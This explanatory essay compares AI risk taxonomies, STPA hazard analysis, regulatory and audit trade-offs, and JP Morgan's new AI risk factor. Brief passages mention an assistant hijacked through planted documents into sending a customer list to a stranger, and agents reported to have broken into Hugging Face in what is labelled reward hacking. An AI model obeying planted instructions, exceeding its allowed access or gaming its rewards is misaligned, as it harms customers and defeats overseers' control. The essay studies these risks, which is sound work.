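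The available evidence is weak as well. Benchmarks can indicate that a model has a capability but not how often people will use it to do harm. Incident reports often leave out what the AI contributed, and expert estimates are expensive and open to bias. Workshop participants thought many current estimates are lower bounds, because any risk model covers only some of the possible scenarios. A lower bound can help a company choose between two safeguards, but it is a poor basis for declaring a system safe.

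Jackson and colleagues recommend using several models with different assumptions. Suppose one analyst expects 100 losses a year from the chatbot and another expects 300, but both find that showing the real fee before payment would prevent more losses than a written warning. The bank could then choose to show the fee with some confidence, even without knowing which estimate is right. The analysts' agreement is useful evidence but not proof, because they could share a mistaken assumption.

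### 595 scenarios for one machine

STPA can take a great deal of work, as a study outside AI shows. Hindmarsh, Crowe and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, applied it to a radiotherapy machine that adjusts its beam as the patient moves. From the 21 control actions in their diagram, they identified 108 unsafe control actions and 595 scenarios. The hospital team and the outside analysts needed many meetings, and they studied only 61 of the scenarios further.

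*Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* explains that STPA produces a list of scenarios without probabilities, whereas a fault tree can include the chance of each failure. To choose among scenarios, Hindmarsh and colleagues asked the hospital team to rate how "interesting" each one was, meaning that it was new, hard to prevent or not covered by existing checks. This is a sensible way to find gaps, but a common and serious problem would get a low rating if staff wrongly believed that existing checks would catch it.

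The results also depend on which scenarios the analysts think of. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal way to write scenarios, partly because beginners "may get stuck" and partly so that reviewers can look for gaps. Rismani and colleagues suggest having several people with different backgrounds analyse the same system and compare their lists. This would help, but they would still miss any scenarios that none of them imagined. Other methods may find some of those. *A novel STPA approach to software safety and security* describes comparisons in which STPA did well, but several of the researchers still recommended combining it with another technique.

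Analyses from different organisations are hard to compare. One bank using STPA might report 40 scenarios and another 600 only because the second divided the work more finely. Rismani and colleagues want industry standards for what a good analysis looks like. Quantitative models are also hard to compare, because experts don't agree on which structure suits which risk.

### Taxonomies as prompts

Some of these weaknesses are a good reason to start with a taxonomy. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues, 2025) compares a taxonomy to a palette of possible risks and points out that it gives little guidance on which ones matter for a particular use. False statements, for example, are a serious problem in a summary of search results, but perhaps not in a brainstorming session for a story. Tracing the chain of events can show which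 risks matter, and the taxonomy can suggest chains analysts wouldn't have thought of.

Rismani and colleagues use taxonomies this way when they list losses. The bank's staff would probably think of lost money on their own. A category called "discrimination" might prompt them to ask whether the chatbot gives more wrong fees to customers who write in a second language, and "goal hijacking" might lead them to ask who can add documents to the folder it searches. They could then trace how each problem would happen and drop any that couldn't happen.

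Shared categories could also make analyses easier to compare. Jackson and colleagues suggest that different groups could build their models from common parts, such as a standard list of the steps in an attack. Cybersecurity has one in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, but there is no equivalent yet for weapons, manipulation or loss of control.

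## What the taxonomies share, where they differ and what each choice costs

Two analysts who use different taxonomies to identify risks can produce very different lists. One using OWASP's list would ask who could plant an instruction for an agent, while one using the *International AI Safety Report* would ask how AI could affect jobs. The table compares ten of the taxonomies.

| Taxonomy | Sorts by | What it sorts | Made for | Can a case fit two categories? | Left out on purpose |
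|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT domains | Mostly effects, partly causes | Risks copied from 74 frameworks | Researchers, policymakers | Yes, but each entry gets one | Frameworks for a single industry |
| China's framework | Where the risk arises | Risks | Developers, service providers, users | Yes; hallucination appears twice | Probably state surveillance, absent from version 1.0 |
| La Malfa and colleagues | What went wrong, or who suffers | Scenarios of agents at work | Employers | Yes | Tasks done without a computer |
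| *International AI Safety Report* (2026) | Intent, failure and scale | Risks of general-purpose AI | Policymakers | Yes | Established risks, such as bias |
| Google DeepMind's four areas | What a developer can do | Severe harms to humanity | Developers | Yes | Mistakes and structural risks, named but set aside |
| EU AI Act (systems) | Intended use | Whole systems | Companies, regulators | Yes; duties add up | Specific duties for minimal-risk uses |
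| EU Code of Practice | Kind of large-scale danger | Risks of the most capable models | Model providers | Yes | Risks that weaker models also pose |
| Eticas | Test method | Risks an auditor can test | Auditors | Seldom; it merges risks that auditors test together | Copyright |
| Brundage and colleagues | How the harm comes about | Harms from leading developers' AI | Auditors | Less often; one category excludes two others | Structural risks |
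| OWASP's agent list | How an agent goes wrong | Security risks of agents | Developers, security teams | Yes | Risks of language models alone, which have their own list |

Most of these taxonomies cover deliberate misuse and AI that makes mistakes. They differ more in what they exclude. Each exclusion is reasonable by itself, but several taxonomies can exclude the same risk. Discrimination, for example, has no section in the *International AI Safety Report* and isn't one of the Code of Practice's four named risks, and the EU's rules on biased hiring tools aren't in force yet. Similarly, DeepMind's researchers leave structural risks to others, as do Brundage and colleagues.

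### Five reasons a risk goes missing

Some gaps in taxonomies are risks that nobody has listed. For example, most of the older taxonomies that La Malfa and colleagues examined had no category for operational failures. Once someone notices such a gap, adding a category closes it.

Other risks fall into two categories at once. When the hijacked assistant sent a customer list to a stranger, the team in charge of the model and the team in charge of permissions could each think the other was responsible for it.

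Researchers are divided in a similar way. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, studied 3,555 papers from AI safety and AI ethics, and warn that neither field may address problems that involve both. They had a language model rate how much each paper engaged with the other field, and 95.4% fell into a group they call "disengagement". This figure probably overstates the neglect, since a paper on biased face recognition may have no reason to discuss loss of control.

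Some harms are too gradual to count as incidents, such as an accountant's slow loss of the ability to spot an agent's mistakes. A taxonomy that uses incidents to rate severity can give such harms a low priority even when it lists them. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a taxonomy of risks in how organisations control AI systems' identities and access, bases severity partly on documented incidents. A growing structural risk that hasn't yet caused incidents on a large scale can therefore be rated only "medium".

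A risk can also lack a responsible party, as gradual disempowerment does. Even if a taxonomy includes such a risk, a regulator may not know who should be required to address it.

Finally, a developer may list a risk and release a model without testing for it, as OpenAI did with sycophancy in April 2025.

### What regulators have to trade

A list of uses, like the one in the EU AI Act, gives companies legal certainty because they can look up their duties. But it works badly for products like the office agent, which ranked job candidates although nobody had sold it as a hiring tool. A general duty to prevent harm would cover the agent, but neither the seller nor the employer could be sure what the duty required. The Code of Practice combines the two approaches, but its open-ended search for further risks leaves much more to the provider's discretion than its four named risks do.

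Lists of AI risks also have to change. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* quotes a United Nations advisory body that called it a "fool's errand" to make a comprehensive list of AI risks "for all time". But every change leaves companies with less certainty. Golpayegani and colleagues developed a vocabulary for documenting AI risks while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, and had to work through seven versions of the Act between April 2021 and July 2024. The Act changed again in July 2026, and the European Commission can amend the list of high-risk uses without the full legislative process.

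Golpayegani and colleagues point out that companies therefore can't be certain what information they will need to keep. If a bank keeps only the records that today's list requires and its chatbot is classified as high-risk next year, it may be unable to show how it tested earlier versions. Regulators could reduce this problem by updating lists on fixed dates, with plenty of notice, and making faster changes only in emergencies.

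Some duties work even if the list of risks is incomplete. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) points out that nobody can reliably estimate the probability of many AI risks, and presents a guide that recommends reducing society's vulnerabilities, limiting how far harm spreads and staying able to adapt. For example, a hospital that can quickly go back to scheduling operations by hand has some protection whether the disruption comes from a faulty agent, a hijacked one or a cause that no taxonomy includes. However, a regulator would have to decide how quickly the hospital must switch, and the plan works only if the staff still know how to schedule by hand.

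The third trade-off is between giving duties to those who control the AI and to those who see the harm. Even a very large deployer can't comply alone with laws that separate providers from deployers. JPMorganChase, the largest US bank, has written to its AI suppliers about such laws, asking them to build in record keeping, human oversight and ways to disclose AI-generated content. It explains that it relies on suppliers to meet these requirements so that it can fulfil its own obligations.

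Many faults appear only in use, so if only the supplier has duties, it may never hear about a fault it could fix. Giving duties only to the deployer may also leave the fault in place, because the deployer may be unable to change the model. A regulator could require the deployer to report the problem and stop using the system if necessary, and require the supplier to investigate and repair it. These duties are harder to enforce than a duty on one company, since each company can claim to be waiting for the other, so both duties need deadlines.

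### What auditors have to trade

Auditors have to choose between testing many risks and testing a few thoroughly. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* argues that the OECD's five AI principles are too coarse for planning an audit and that the 314 risk types in AIR 2024, a taxonomy based on laws and company policies, are too cumbersome to use. Its own 70 subcategories are a compromise, but no audit covers them all. An auditor with 60 working days could test 30 subcategories for two days each, or ten for six days each. The first plan is more likely to find a problem in an area that everyone has neglected, while the second is more likely to find one that appears only under intensive testing.

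The most detailed tests also tend to cover what clients have asked about. Eticas has assessed more than fifty systems in twelve sectors, and says its best-developed categories are the ones that came up repeatedly in this work. That experience is a good reason to trust those categories, but risks in sectors that rarely hire auditors will probably get less attention.

Auditors must also choose between making audits comparable and fitting tests to each system. Eticas uses common definitions and grading rules for every audit, but designs tests for each class of system and adjusts them for particular sectors. It expects audits that share its definitions to be comparable "at the conceptual level" even if the tests differ. Their results may still be less comparable than a customer would assume. In Eticas's email example, two auditors who showed the model different numbers of leaks would report very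 different disclosure rates under the same label.

*Troubling Taxonomies in GenAI Evaluation* (2024) argues that societal impacts depend on the application and its context and can't be measured on a common scale, so evaluations based on existing taxonomies are inherently limited. This argument is strong for impacts such as those on trust in the news but weaker for leaked email addresses, which an auditor can count in much the same way whatever the application. An auditor could run a small set of identical tests on every chatbot, add others designed for each product, and report the two sets separately.

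### JP Morgan's new risk factor

In its annual report for 2025, JP Morgan listed AI as a separate risk factor for the first time, according to WatersTechnology's *AI won’t stay in its risk category*. Risk factors are the dangers that US companies must describe to their investors. JPMorganChase sorts its own under 12 headings and put AI under "Strategic", alongside competition and climate change. But most of what it describes there could also go elsewhere:

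| Risk in the new AI entry | Another heading that fits |
|---|---|
| Failures, and wrong or biased output | Operational |
| AI agents that reach sensitive data | Operational |
| Cyberattacks that use AI | Operational |
| Conflicting or fast-changing AI laws | Legal and regulatory |
| Competitors that adopt AI faster | None; this is strategic |
| AI agents that come between the bank and its customers | None; this is strategic |
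| Staff shortages and lost skills from over-reliance on AI | People |

The bank also mentions AI in its entries on cyberattacks and competition. The summary at the start of its risk factors doesn't mention AI, so investors who read only the summary would miss the new entry.

The boundaries between categories can be unclear even to the people in charge. The bank's report already placed cyberattacks under "Operational" when, at the annual meeting in May 2026, someone asked its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, whether the growing use of AI and digital tools had made operational risk the biggest threat. Dimon said that the biggest threat was cyber, and that the answer was yes if cyber counted as operational risk.

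There is a good case for keeping AI in the existing categories. A bank already has specialists in cyberattacks and legal compliance, and a separate AI team might duplicate their work or leave everyone unsure who is responsible. But the bank might use the same model for customer service, fraud detection and trading. If the model failed in all three on the same day, separate categories could make this look like three small, unrelated problems.

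Using both a separate entry and the older categories, as JP Morgan did, seems best. The separate entry draws attention to the common cause and lets the bank warn about lost skills without waiting for an incident. The older categories can still determine who deals with each part. But JP Morgan's report is written for investors and doesn't establish who manages these risks inside the bank.

WatersTechnology sees the new entry as a sign that banks are rethinking their risk categories, although one bank's filing is weak evidence about the others. Citing two people familiar with the matter, Almazora (2026) reports in *Jamie Dimon leads new industry push to manage AI risks across banking* that Dimon is also trying to unite American companies around a common approach to AI risk. If that approach includes shared statistics, companies will have to agree on, for example, whether an AI-assisted cyberattack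 is an AI risk, an operational risk or both.

### Whose harms get a name

Domino and Weedon (2026) argue in *Who Is AI Risk For?* that naming risks is a choice about whose harms count. Institutions build taxonomies for their own purposes, and the names they choose influence what people measure and where they look for solutions. Describing a risk as a property of the model makes the developer and its technical experts responsible for managing it, and leaves less attention for the rights of the people affected and what they are owed.

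Their examples include the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. News reports described a "rogue" agent and out-of-control AI. An independent investigation excluded governance from its scope, though it described several human design decisions that contributed to the break-in. OpenAI later acknowledged that one of its teams had noticed an agent from the experiment accessing the internet in May. A label such as "reward hacking" describes the agents' behaviour correctly but wouldn't lead anyone to ask what the company did with that information.

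There is also a strong case for shared technical categories. Domino and Weedon recognise that companies use taxonomies partly to provide a common language. An engineer who wants to prevent another such break-in needs to find earlier cases with the same technical cause, and a label such as "violation of rights" is too broad for that. Golpayegani and colleagues also want categories that software can read, so that providers, deployers and regulators can exchange records without reinterpreting them. Most existing taxonomies are only text in research papers, and the MIT repository is a spreadsheet.

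The two positions are compatible for record keeping, because a database can use separate labels for the technical fault, who was harmed and who owes them a remedy. They conflict when money is short, because a company that can afford only one more test must choose, for example, between testing for cyberattacks and testing for unfair treatment of customers. No labelling scheme can settle that choice, but a company is unlikely to consider a harm that has no label.

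### Which repairs close which gaps

People who maintain taxonomies have several practical ways to improve them:

| Repair | Gap it addresses | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Several labels for one risk | Risks that need two categories | Decide who must act |
| Written boundary rules | Risks that people place in different categories | Supply missing facts |
| A reviewed "other" category | Risks nobody listed | Catch harms nobody reports |
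| Crosswalks between taxonomies | Risks missing from one list but present in another | Find risks missing from every list |
| Version numbers | None directly, but they keep old records usable when the list changes | Show which version is better |

None of these does much about gradual harms or harms with no responsible party. Gradual harms need regular measurement, such as tests of workers' skills, and harms with no responsible party may need rules that bind every competitor. A risk that is listed but untested needs a test, and until there is one, the audit report needs a visible blank for that risk.

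Using several labels is the easiest fix. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh allowed up to three per paper when they sorted research by topic, and an incident database could do the same. Its maintainers would then have to specify whether each percentage is a share of incidents or of labels. If 100 incidents have 150 labels and 30 of the incidents involve privacy, privacy accounts for 30% of incidents but only 20% of labels. A regulator would also need to decide which label takes priority, or two companies could each argue that the other's label does.

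Boundary rules can settle which label to use. One rule might be to label an incident by the earliest failure that someone could have corrected, which would place the bank chatbot's wrong fee under outdated documents. Such a rule makes labelling more consistent, but it can also hide the other causes, so it works best when the remaining labels stay in the record. People also need evidence to apply a rule. Cisco's distinction between hijacking and drift is clearly defined, but nobody can apply it reliably if the logs are missing.

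An "other" category helps only if someone regularly reads what is in it. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) describes a related check on a fixed list of ten categories for AI risks in companies' annual reports. A language model that had not seen the list was given 100 mentions of AI risk to label in its own words, and it labelled 96 of them. Many of its 107 labels were near-duplicates, so this kind of labelling would be impractical for following trends over time, but the labels revealed no major theme that the ten categories had missed.

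It is sensible to use fixed categories for counting and free labels for an occasional check. But all 100 mentions in this check came from passages already labelled as describing risks, so the check couldn't have found a kind of risk that the labelling had overlooked.

Eticas keeps new categories internal while they are "emerging". It first added agentic AI this way, with seven subcategories, and made it public after mapping it to other frameworks and trying out some tests. This avoids publishing vague definitions, but it also means outsiders can't point out mistakes until late in the process.

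Crosswalks match the categories of one taxonomy to those of another. Eticas has mapped its taxonomy to 18 frameworks and grades each match as exact, close, broader, narrower or related. The grades matter because frameworks don't all list the same kind of thing. Eticas's subcategory for unequal outcomes between protected groups has ten matches in eight frameworks, and none is exact. One match is an international standard's requirement to carry out an impact assessment, which is an activity rather than a harm. A company could complete the assessment and still treat people unfairly, so evidence for one category doesn't automatically count for the category it is matched to.

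Version numbers also keep readers from mistaking a longer list of risks for worse testing. Version 2 of Eticas's taxonomy had a subcategory for leaks of personal data with three mechanisms, two of which had tests. In version 3, Eticas broadened the subcategory to sensitive information and gave it four mechanisms, still with tests for two. The share of mechanisms with a test fell from 67% to 50%, although nobody had removed a test. Eticas records which version each audit used and redirects the old label to the new one, so a reader can trace the drop to the change in the list.
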